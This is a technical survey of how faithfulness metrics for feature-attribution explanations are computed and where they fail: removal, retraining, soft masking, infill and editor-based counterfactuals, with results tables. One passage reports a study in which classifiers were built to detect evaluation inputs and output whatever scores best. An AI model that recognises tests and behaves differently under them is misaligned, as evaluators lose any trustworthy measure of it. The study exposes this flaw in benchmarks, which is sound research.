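Hase and colleagues' solution, counterfactual training, makes incomplete inputs familiar to the model by including them in its training data. Each batch includes every example twice, once in full and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. Both versions have the same label.

Training can keep the original label even when the words that justified it are missing because, according to the supplement, an ideal model will weigh the evidence it has, given that some is missing. The model minimizes its training loss by outputting the probability of each label given the visible words. When almost no words are visible, these probabilities are close to the class frequencies, which are a much better reference point than an arbitrary f(mask). The drawback, as with Sarpong and Commey's second definition, is that the visible words can reveal the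 missing ones.

Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On incomplete inputs, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal functions, though attention masking still beat zero embeddings by 2.23 points with 80 percent of tokens missing. The test on incomplete inputs covered only BERT on SNLI, where the three best functions were already closest, and it left out marginalising because of the computation it required.

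The next experiment compared ways of finding important words on both kinds of model, using attention masking for the test. LIME and integrated gradients score each word. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, whatever happens to the other words. The remaining methods search for the set of words with the best score. Random search tries many sets and keeps the best, while parallel local search, the paper's own method, runs ten searches that each swap words and accept swaps that improve the score. Most methods were limited to about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

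The table shows sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Method | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Ordered search | −1.45 | 15.06 |
| Taylor search | 6.91 | 28.00 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 33.98 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

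Anchors beats LIME by about 8 points on the standard models but loses to it by about 4 on the retrained ones, where LIME rises from seventh place to fourth.

This reversal did not occur on the other five datasets, where LIME had better sufficiency than Anchors with both kinds of training. For comprehensiveness on SNLI, only two of the eight methods changed rank: Anchors and gradient search, which were adjacent, swapped places.

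Retraining changed the size of the scores more generally. A negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident with a few selected words than with the whole input. Random search had a negative sufficiency on the standard SNLI models, but its score was 15.38 after retraining. Its comprehensiveness also got worse on every dataset, falling from 55.78 to 31.62 on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hase and colleagues explain that sets of words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. A search can then get a good score by finding inputs that produce odd outputs.

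They conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer standard models because those models look easier to explain. But the lower comprehensiveness may have another cause. Training with most of the words missing can teach a model to rely on whatever remains, so that losing a few important words actually matters less. We can't tell from the scores whether the measurement improved or the model changed.

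### Which model the score describes

This matters when people want to explain a model already in use, because the score describes the retrained model, which is only a substitute for it. It isn't a problem when the retrained model is the one they deploy and explain.

ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, replaces the pixels that an attribution method scores highest with the mean colour. It does this for every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy drops, the better the attribution method.

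Their strongest evidence for retraining comes from removing 90 percent of ImageNet pixels at random. The original ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent on complete images to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task remained, so most of the original drop must have occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network.

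Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy still drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But those pixels could contain information that the original network didn't use.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows how much this matters. In one experiment, half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs was removed. Accuracy after retraining was 71 percent when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 percent when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. As an explanation, the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score, even though neither removal used any information about a model. Blurring an attribution map also improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information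 about the model.

ROAR can also err in the other direction, because the shape of the missing region may reveal the class. For example, the new network can learn to recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Counterfactual training avoids this leak because it chooses what to remove at random.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text by repeatedly masking the tokens ranked most important and retraining the model. Across eight datasets, the faithfulness of an attribution method depended on both the model and the task. Using one model as a stand-in for another is therefore risky, since a result for one may not hold for the other.

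Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) later argued, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, that people should deploy the same model they test instead of testing a stand-in. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch complete and masking between 0 and 100 percent of the tokens in the other half. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

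Their results also support the dictionary example. With every token masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. Removing more words in an ordinary removal test moves these models closer to their output on an empty input. Models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as the rule when every token was masked.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise for models that people cannot replace. It fine-tunes one copy of the model with up to 10 percent of the input removed at random. The attributions come from the original model, and the test uses the copy's outputs. The test removes a random half of the top-ranked features rather than all of them, up to the same limit of 10 percent of the input, and averages over 50 draws. The same copy works for every attribution method, so comparing two methods took 4,026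 seconds, against 7,378 for ROAR.

The F-Fidelity paper checked the test itself on explanations whose correct order was known. It added increasing amounts of noise to one set of attributions to make six versions, from best to worst. A correlation of −1 means that removing the top features ranked the versions correctly. For a ResNet on small photographs with GradCAM attributions, ordinary removal scored 0.81, and ROAR scored 0.99, which is almost exactly the wrong order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60, which is better but far from perfect.

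On text, ordinary removal already worked well, with correlations of −1.00 for a recurrent network on SST-2 and −0.94 for a small transformer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler tests may be enough for many text models. Their result is compatible with the reversal on SNLI, because noise levels 20 percent apart are easier to rank than two competing methods such as LIME and Anchors.

F-Fidelity's copy is much closer to the original model than ROAR's new networks are, but it is still a different model. One vision transformer's accuracy on complete images fell from 50.25 to 46.91 percent after fine-tuning. Removing more of the input during fine-tuning made the copies more robust but reduced their agreement with the original's predictions.

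Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model's weights unchanged. They apply a linear correction, Wz + b, to the class scores z for incomplete inputs, and fit W and b so that the result matches the model's prediction on the complete input. With two classes, they need to fit only six numbers. The correction needs no access to the model's internals. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions as well as to image classifiers.

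It also improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP on brain scans. Some of that improvement is likely by design, because the correction is meant to restore the original prediction, and sufficiency scores are better when that prediction is preserved. A better sufficiency score alone therefore does not show that the explanation is more faithful.

The most thorough option is to train the model with removal from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to reconstruct text in which random tokens are masked. From pretraining onwards, a mask means "no information at this position", so no stand-in is needed. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

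Random masks still differ from the masks that an attribution method selects. Hase and colleagues note in the supplement that an exact match would require training on the selected masks, which could take up to 1,000 times as many passes through the model. To reduce the computation, they tried using real explanations only in the last round of training. The resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of standard models, which suggests that these models were less robust than those trained on random removals.

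## Masking part of each embedding

Counterfactual training changes the model so that it can handle missing words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) instead leaves the model unchanged. It keeps every token in place but sets some entries of each token's embedding to zero. The number of zeroed entries depends on the token's attribution score.

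They object to whole-token removal because it can push inputs off-distribution and because it ignores the size of the attribution scores. Suppose two attribution methods both pick "like" and "movie" as the top two words of a review, but one gives nearly all the importance to "like" and the other to "movie". Removing both words gives the two methods the same result.

### Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness

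Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and aᵢ its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbed embedding is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where eᵢ is a list of random zeros and ones, as long as the embedding, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For soft sufficiency, each entry survives with probability aᵢ. For soft comprehensiveness, it survives with probability 1 − aᵢ. A token with a score of 0.75 therefore keeps about three quarters of its entries in the first case and about one quarter in the second.

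Write D(X′) = max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | X′)) for the drop in the probability of the predicted class ŷ, and D(0) for the drop when every embedding is zero. Zhao and Aletras normalise both scores by D(0), and their formulas simplify to

Soft-NS = 1 − D(X′ with important entries kept) / D(0)

Soft-NC = D(X′ with important entries removed) / D(0)

Higher is better for both scores, unlike the original sufficiency score, where lower is better. Every token counts in proportion to its importance score, so users don't have to choose how many tokens count as "top". Zhao and Aletras also tried adding noise to the embeddings and scaling the attention instead, but both worked less well, perhaps because they needed more tuning.

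### Telling real explanations from random ones

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real model's prediction, so Zhao and Aletras judged the metrics by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution better than random numbers for the same input. They used five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The "hard" metrics in the table are the whole-token versions.

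| Dataset | Model | Hard comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Hard sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | BERT | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | SciBERT | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG (news topics) | BERT | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | RoBERTa | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
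| Average | | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft metrics did better on average and in six of the eight comparisons. But picking at random would favor the real attribution half the time, so the soft metrics are close to chance and the hard ones are below it. Ties may explain some of these low results. Both kinds of metric treat a rise in confidence as a drop of zero, so two explanations can tie, which counts against the metric. Even so, an average of 0.529 is a weak basis for choosing between attribution methods, which presumably differ less from each other than from random numbers.

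### The adaptation to generative models

In a classifier with two classes, the probability of the predicted class falls gradually as information disappears. A generative model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found that the probability of the original next token often fell almost to zero whatever they removed, so the drop could not separate good explanations from bad ones. They measured the change in the whole distribution instead, using the Hellinger distance:

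H(P, P′) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)² ), summed over the vocabulary

This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. It replaces D in both formulas. Unlike D, it has no direction, so a perturbation that makes the model more confident in its original token also counts as a change.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their attribution method, ReAGent, replaces random sets of tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa and records how far the probability of the next token falls. It had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods.

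### Higher scores keep and remove more text

Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) identified a flaw in these metrics. The attribution scores also determine how much of the input remains. The sufficiency test keeps 20 percent of the input if the scores average 0.2 and 60 percent if they average 0.6.

Zhao and Aletras, as well as Zhao and Shan, draw a separate zero or one for each entry of an embedding. Huang and Chan's later version draws a single zero or one for each token, so an embedding either stays intact or becomes all zeros. Both versions keep the same expected share of the input and have the same flaw.

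Suppose a model outputs 1 for a ten-token text and 0 for a blank one, and its output is the sum of the tokens' contributions. Two important tokens contribute 0.3 each, and the other eight contribute 0.05 each. Keeping a token with probability aᵢ, its score, preserves aᵢ times its contribution on average, and removing it with probability aᵢ removes the same amount. Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness therefore have the same expected value in this model, which is the sum of each token's score times its contribution.

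| Heatmap | Score of each important token | Score of each other token | Tokens expected to survive | Both soft metrics | Both metrics with four tokens expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | **0.58** |
| High scores | 0.80 | 0.55 | 6 | **0.70** | 0.53 |
| Same score everywhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Wrong order | 0.40 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

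The first two heatmaps rank the tokens identically, but the second scores 0.70 and the first only 0.40. The first also scores lower than a heatmap that weights all tokens equally and one that ranks them in the wrong order. In the extreme case, a heatmap that gives every token a score of 1 keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test and removes all of it in the comprehensiveness test, so it scores 1 on both even though it contains no information about which tokens matter.

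The diagnosticity test has the same weakness, since real and random importance scores can differ in size. For one news article, integrated gradients had a soft comprehensiveness of 0.997 and a soft sufficiency of 0.962, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. When whole tokens were removed instead, the two explanations scored almost the same. A very faithful explanation could produce the large gap in the soft metrics, but so could one with high importance scores throughout.

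Adding the two metrics together makes the problem worse, because larger scores raise both. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) added them in *Noiser*, which tested Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with the entry-by-entry mask. Their own method, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when noise is added to each embedding, had by far the highest total on a dataset of simple facts. They also asked a second language model to guess the answer from the top-ranked half of the words. It succeeded 51 percent of the time with occlusion's ranking and 45 percent with Noiser's. The size of the scores cannot affect these results, because every method supplies half the words, but the test measures what another model can guess rather than what the original model used.

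### Fixing the amount of text

Huang and Chan correct the flaw by making every attribution method keep the same expected share π of the tokens. They raise each score to a power α and choose α so that the new scores average π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, summed over the m tokens

Powers below 1 raise the scores and powers above 1 lower them, without changing their order. Putting the transformed scores into the usual formulas gives π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. For comprehensiveness, π is the expected share that the test removes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random masks for each value, and report the area under the resulting curve.

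The last column of the ten-token example applies this correction with π = 0.4. α is about 0.51 for the low-scoring heatmap and 1.83 for the high-scoring one. Both now rank above the uninformative heatmap, and the heatmap with the wrong order ranks last. The first two still differ because a sharper contrast between important and unimportant tokens improves the result on this metric.

An early version of the paper uses a Llama model to compare the original and corrected metrics on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's representation inside the model to zero.

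| Attribution method | Words expected to survive | Soft-NS (rank) | π-Soft-NS (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.572 (1) |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.557 (2) |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 (3) | 0.384 (8=) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (4) | 0.412 (5) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (5=) | 0.401 (6) |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 (5=) | 0.420 (4) |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 (7) | 0.384 (8=) |
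| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (8) | 0.526 (3) |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (9) | 0.398 (7) |

Before the correction, the scores largely follow the number of surviving words. Afterwards, attention rises from eighth place to third, and layer gradient × activation falls from third to joint last. But random scores stay in second place, which is a serious problem for a measure of faithfulness. On a Mistral model, random scores had the best average π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral relies on evidence spread across the text, so random removal disrupts it more. That might explain why random removal scored well, but the best average still went to an explanation that contains no information about the model.

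The revised version reports more plausible results. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random scores come last on π-Soft-NS, at 0.510, and attention comes first, at 0.619. On π-Soft-NC, random scores still score higher than three of the seven real methods, including integrated gradients. Grad-ELLM comes first on π-Soft-NC and fifth on π-Soft-NS. It had some advantage in the paper's main experiments, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines by picking the setting that scored best for each dataset and model.

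The ranking also depends on whether the model's attention weights can change after the perturbation. In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan reuse the attention weights from the complete text, so masking a token changes only the content the model receives from it. In this variant, Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of nine on both metrics for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DeepLIFT ranks first on sufficiency, and value zeroing ranks first on comprehensiveness.

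ReAGent, which scored best under the original metrics, is barely better than random scores on sufficiency in this variant (0.506 against 0.482) and worse on comprehensiveness (0.443 against 0.466). The correction may not be the only reason. Zhao and Shan allowed ReAGent 3,000 steps, but Huang and Chan limited it to 32 to save computation and also used different models.

### Whether partial masks stay on distribution

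Zhao and Aletras say their metrics are less affected by unusual inputs because no token disappears completely. They describe the mask as a form of dropout, a training technique that sets random entries to zero. BERT was trained with 10 percent dropout, so its training included some incomplete vectors. But the soft metrics can remove 90 percent of an embedding and, unlike dropout, they don't scale up the remaining entries to compensate.

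In normal use, a language model receives only the vectors in its embedding table, and a partly zeroed vector is almost never one of them. Zeroing entries also changes the vector's direction. If a random share q of the entries is kept, the cosine similarity to the original vector is about √q, or 0.71 when half are kept and 0.45 when a fifth are. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues warn that even small changes to embeddings can push a text input off-distribution, so they limit the noise in their attribution method, but the soft metrics they use to evaluate it have no such limit.

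Masking whole tokens avoids these half-erased vectors but brings back the problem that soft metrics were meant to solve. Unmasked tokens keep their normal embeddings, and masked tokens get all zeros. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, replacing embeddings with zeros did worse than using the mask token.

Some of the early Llama results suggest that this matters. With random scores, the average π-Soft-NC on BoolQ was 2.38, so removing some tokens changed the output more than twice as much as removing all of them. If masking only removed information, a blank input should usually have the largest effect. The remaining words could have pointed to the wrong answer, but this is less likely to explain such a large average when the removals are random. In the revised version, the BoolQ averages for both Llama models are below 1, so the excess may have come from the earlier set-up rather than from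 masking in general.

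## Deleting words versus replacing them with other text

Changing the words themselves avoids zeroed embeddings, and the two main ways to do it are deleting words and replacing them with others. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two in March 2026 with a framework called ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation). They tested attention weights and gradients as attribution methods on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The four English datasets were SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, AG News and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations.

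### Deletion and infill

ICE's sufficiency test keeps only the 20 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, which is one word in "The film was surprisingly good". If that word is "good", deletion gives the model "good" on its own. Infill, the text version of resample ablation, keeps all five positions and fills the other four with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, which might give "her minutes plot the good".

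Infill preserves the text's length and uses only real words, but the result may not make sense. The same is true of the images that Blücher and colleagues filled with patches from other photographs.

The borrowed words can also introduce evidence that wasn't in the original text. For example, inserting "dull" next to "good" may make the model less confident, even though "dull" wasn't in the original review. ICE therefore blacklists words that reveal the label. Of 490 examples checked, 3.7 percent still contained such words, but their results differed from the rest by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The blacklist contained no topic words for AG News.

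### Scoring against 50 random selections

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.78 with the whole text, 0.50 with no evidence and 0.72 with only the selected words. ICE measures how much of the difference the selected words recover:

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28 ≈ 0.79

ICE needs only two extra model outputs for this, so it takes much less computation than Edin and colleagues' normalisation, but its score has no fixed range. If the model's output for the selected words were 0.80, their score would be 1.07. The score also becomes unstable when the whole text barely changes the model's confidence.

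ICE then draws 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and scores each the same way. The win rate is the share of these sets that score lower than the attribution method's choice, averaged over about 500 texts. If the method's choice scores higher than 40 of the 50 sets on one text, its win rate on that text is 80 percent. A method that picks tokens at random should get about 50 percent. ICE treats anything above 55 percent as positive evidence of faithfulness and calls a result below 50 percent "anti-faithful".

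Normalisation doesn't affect which set wins, provided the whole text raises the model's confidence, because every set for a given text has the same two reference values. Text length does affect the win rate, which makes results on short SST-2 sentences hard to compare with those on IMDB reviews. When one word is selected from a five-word text, about 10 of the 50 random sets will contain exactly the word that the attribution method picked, so if ties count as losses, even a perfect method wins only about 80 percent of the time.

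Replacing words with mask tokens gave much lower win rates than deleting them in a trial with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences. Attention's win rate was 59.8 percent with deletion, 12.9 percent with a token for unknown words and 13.4 percent with padding. For gradients, the win rates were 52.8, 22.0 and 21.6 percent. Basu and Chakraborty explain that masking makes generative models produce degenerate outputs. GPT-2 learned to continue ordinary text, which looks nothing like a row of padding tokens. The low win rates indicate that the test is broken, since even a useless attribution method should get about 50 percent. They could arise if the output hardly depends on which words remain, so that many sets of words tie.

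### How much the perturbation matters

The table shows attention's win rate in percent, first with deletion and then with infill.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 → 45.5 | 50.3 → 49.4 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 → 52.7 | 71.3 → **91.8** | **86.4** → 42.6 | 56.0 → 56.9 |
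| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 → 51.5 | 52.5 → **75.3** | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 96.3 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 → 56.1 | 83.8 → 89.8 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 → 53.9 | 84.6 → 80.5 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 |

The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate falls from 86.4 percent with deletion to 42.6 percent with infill. Gradients stay near 83 percent with both, so attention is slightly better than gradients with deletion and far worse with infill. The dataset alone cannot explain the drop, because attention's win rate with infill is at least 65.5 percent for each of the other six models.

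This case is unusual. The median absolute gap between the two perturbations is 3.2 points, and the mean is 6.5, or 5.1 without this case. The gap is 9 points or less in 24 of the 28 comparisons. But in five of the 28, the two results fall on opposite sides of the 55 percent threshold, so the choice of perturbation determines whether ICE finds evidence of faithfulness.

On IMDB, the largest changes go the other way. Infill raises attention's win rate by 20.5 points for Llama 3.2 and 22.8 for Llama 3.1. The rate also rises for Qwen and Mistral but falls slightly for the other three models. The gains may occur because reviewers repeat their verdict in long reviews. A random fifth of the words may still convey the verdict when the rest are deleted, so a good selection has little advantage. Unrelated filler could obscure the verdict more in a random selection than in a good one. The experiment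 doesn't test this explanation.

Other set-up choices can matter just as much. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention beat gradients by 72.7 to 62.0 percent with one prompt but lost by 43.4 to 55.2 percent with a shorter one. Part of this difference may be real, since a model can process the same text differently after a different instruction. In German, keeping 50 percent of the tokens instead of 10 percent raised attention's win rate on GPT-2 from 47.2 to 66.6 percent and lowered that of gradients from 54.5 to 42.0 percent.

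### What random selections cancel

Removing almost any words lowers a model's confidence, so a large drop is little evidence for an explanation unless it is compared with the drop from removing random words. Across 120 combinations, ICE and the raw comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues disagreed 44 percent of the time. In 92 percent of these disagreements, the explanation did well on the raw score but not on ICE. The raw scores were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but removing random words produced scores about as high.

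Comparison with random selections also shows that some explanations are worse than chance. With deletion, this was true for 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Four of these used attention and 14 used gradients, which is half of the 28 gradient combinations. For one review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient explanation for Llama 3.1 included the word "a" but none of the adjectives, and it did worse than all 50 random sets.

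Every set has the same size, so an attribution method can't improve its result by keeping more text, which was the flaw Huang and Chan found in the soft metrics. But sets of the same size can still damage a text in different ways. For example, an attribution method may choose neighbouring words, while randomly chosen words are scattered. This difference mattered greatly in Song and colleagues' experiment on images.

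The win rate also does not measure the size of each win. ICE reports a separate effect size, which measures the attribution method's lead over random sets relative to their spread. Gradients for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI had a win rate of 97.2 percent and an effect size of 2.50. Attention for Llama 3.2 had a lower win rate, 86.4 percent, but a larger effect size, 3.77.

A model can even get high scores by detecting the test inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, gave BERT classifiers a detector that distinguishes complete texts from texts with the explanation removed and from explanations alone. The original classifier handles complete texts. For the other two kinds of input, the system outputs whatever confidence gives the best score.

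On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete texts. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best method, scored on the unmodified classifier. Comparing attention with random sets might not reveal the trick, because a detector trained on texts cut according to attention could recognise those and miss texts cut at random, which would give attention a very high win rate.

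Ordinary models have no such detector. The result still shows that high comprehensiveness is compatible with any behaviour on complete texts, because a model can treat incomplete texts differently.

### Replacing words with a language model

A language model can write fluent replacements, whereas filler from other texts is not fluent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained editor models to write such replacements. Their test leaves the model under study unchanged, whereas F-Fidelity changes it.

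They masked 5 to 50 percent of the tokens in each example, added the example's label and trained an editor to reproduce the original text. They fine-tuned three editors, based on Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B.

In the test, an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the runner-up. The editor gets the runner-up label and the text with the top 10 percent of tokens masked, and fills the gaps. If "good" is masked in the example sentence and the runner-up label is "negative", the editor might write "The film was surprisingly dull". If the prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10 percent, up to 50 percent in total. The more faithful the attribution method, the fewer tokens the editor should have to replace to change the prediction.

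Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned on each dataset and one instruction-tuned for general use. They counted an altered text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 percent of the original texts. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that were off-distribution for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, averaged over masking levels from 10 to 50 percent. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP.

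| Attribution method that picks the tokens | Deletion | Attention masking | Editor (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 19.9 | 80.9 | 2.6 |
| Occlusion | 32.8 | 62.6 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.4 | 65.8 | 0.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 81.4 | 74.1 | 2.3 |
| Gradient-times-input | 83.8 | 70.6 | 1.6 |

With deletion, the percentage of off-distribution texts depended heavily on which attribution method picked the tokens. Gradient-times-input, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients produced such texts about four times as often as gradient norm. With attention masking, gradient norm had the highest percentage, so no method is the most affected in general. Replacing tokens with the unknown-word token pushed at least 97 percent of the texts off-distribution for every method.

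*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations. This is sensible but not enough, because the table shows that deleting the same number of words can produce mostly ordinary inputs for one method and mostly unusual ones for another. Deleting random sets of words of equal size doesn't correct for this, because the percentage of unusual inputs they produce can differ from that of either method.

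No perturbation pushed more than 3.4 percent of the SST-2 texts off-distribution for the fine-tuned Gemma. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuned models being more resilient to damaged inputs. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect odd text, so another possible explanation is that the measure works less well on this model.

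On SST-2, with the smallest editor and each failure counted as 50 percent, changing the fine-tuned model's prediction took an average of 33.5 percent masking with gradient norm and 44.6 percent with random tokens. Integrated gradients (45.7) and KernelSHAP (44.1) were no better than random. The difference between gradient norm and random tokens is clearer in the success rates, since the editor changed 67.5 percent of predictions with gradient norm and 22.5 percent with random tokens.

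The differences were much smaller for the instruction-tuned model. The best method, occlusion, required 40.8 percent masking, compared with 44.8 percent for random tokens. On AG News, no method consistently beat random selection.

One drawback of fluent replacements is that the editor is designed to change the prediction, not just remove information. In "The film was two hours long", the word "long" may contribute almost nothing to a positive prediction, but replacing it with "wasted" could reverse it. An attribution method can therefore score well by finding places where strong new evidence fits, even if the original words there were unimportant. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. The test also takes more computation than deletion because a separate editor must be trained for each task.

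### When different perturbations agree

For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods using the three editors and four simpler replacements. On the fine-tuned model, all seven produced similar rankings. On the instruction-tuned model, only the editors agreed closely with each other, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see as a reason to trust them. But the editors could agree because they share a bias, since all three learned the same task from the same data and edit text towards the runner-up label.

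Research on images supports this concern. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), metrics that gradually change pixels tended to rank attribution methods similarly. ROAD, a metric designed to reduce the off-distribution problem, was negatively correlated with them, a disagreement that anyone using only the similar metrics would have missed.

Agreement between deletion and infill is somewhat stronger evidence, because deletion shortens the text while infill adds unrelated words. For Qwen on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 77.3 percent with deletion and 77.5 percent with infill, and Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this reflects genuine faithfulness. But both perturbations destroy the grammar and keep only a fifth of the original tokens. If Qwen relies on a few telltale words when a sentence is broken, attention will score well on both tests by identifying those words, even if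 Qwen relies on something else in complete sentences.

Madsen and colleagues, who trained Steerling-8B, formally define an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a family of perturbations and the model's training covered the inputs those perturbations produce. Agreement between two perturbations cannot meet the second condition if training covered the inputs from neither.

Two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which comparisons matter, and that people must justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders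 must send to people they refuse credit. The law and the notice's purpose settle some of these choices, but not all.

Deletion is the more relevant test for a model that will receive short, clipped queries, while infill is more relevant for one that must find evidence among irrelevant text. Neither suits a model that will only receive complete, well-written reviews.

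## The same mask applied to embeddings and to hidden states

So far, every replacement has taken place in the text or the embeddings, before the model's first layer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, an attribution method with one version for embeddings and one for hidden states. The two versions are similar enough that comparing them shows what changes when the replacement moves deeper into the network.

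### One replacement vector for the input and one per layer

DiffMask trains a small network, the interpreter, to decide which tokens the model can do without. The interpreter gives each token a gate zᵢ, and the model then runs again on the embeddings

x̂ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

A gate of 1 keeps the embedding, and a gate of 0 replaces it with b, a vector that DiffMask learns along with the interpreter. The other version does the same to the hidden states after layer ℓ and recomputes everything above them:

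ĥᵢ(ℓ) = zᵢ(ℓ) · hᵢ(ℓ) + (1 − zᵢ(ℓ)) · b(ℓ)

The input and each layer each have their own replacement vector, which is the same for all positions and examples. De Cao and colleagues rejected zero vectors because using them would mean assuming that they carry no information, which is a strong assumption about how a model uses its vector space.

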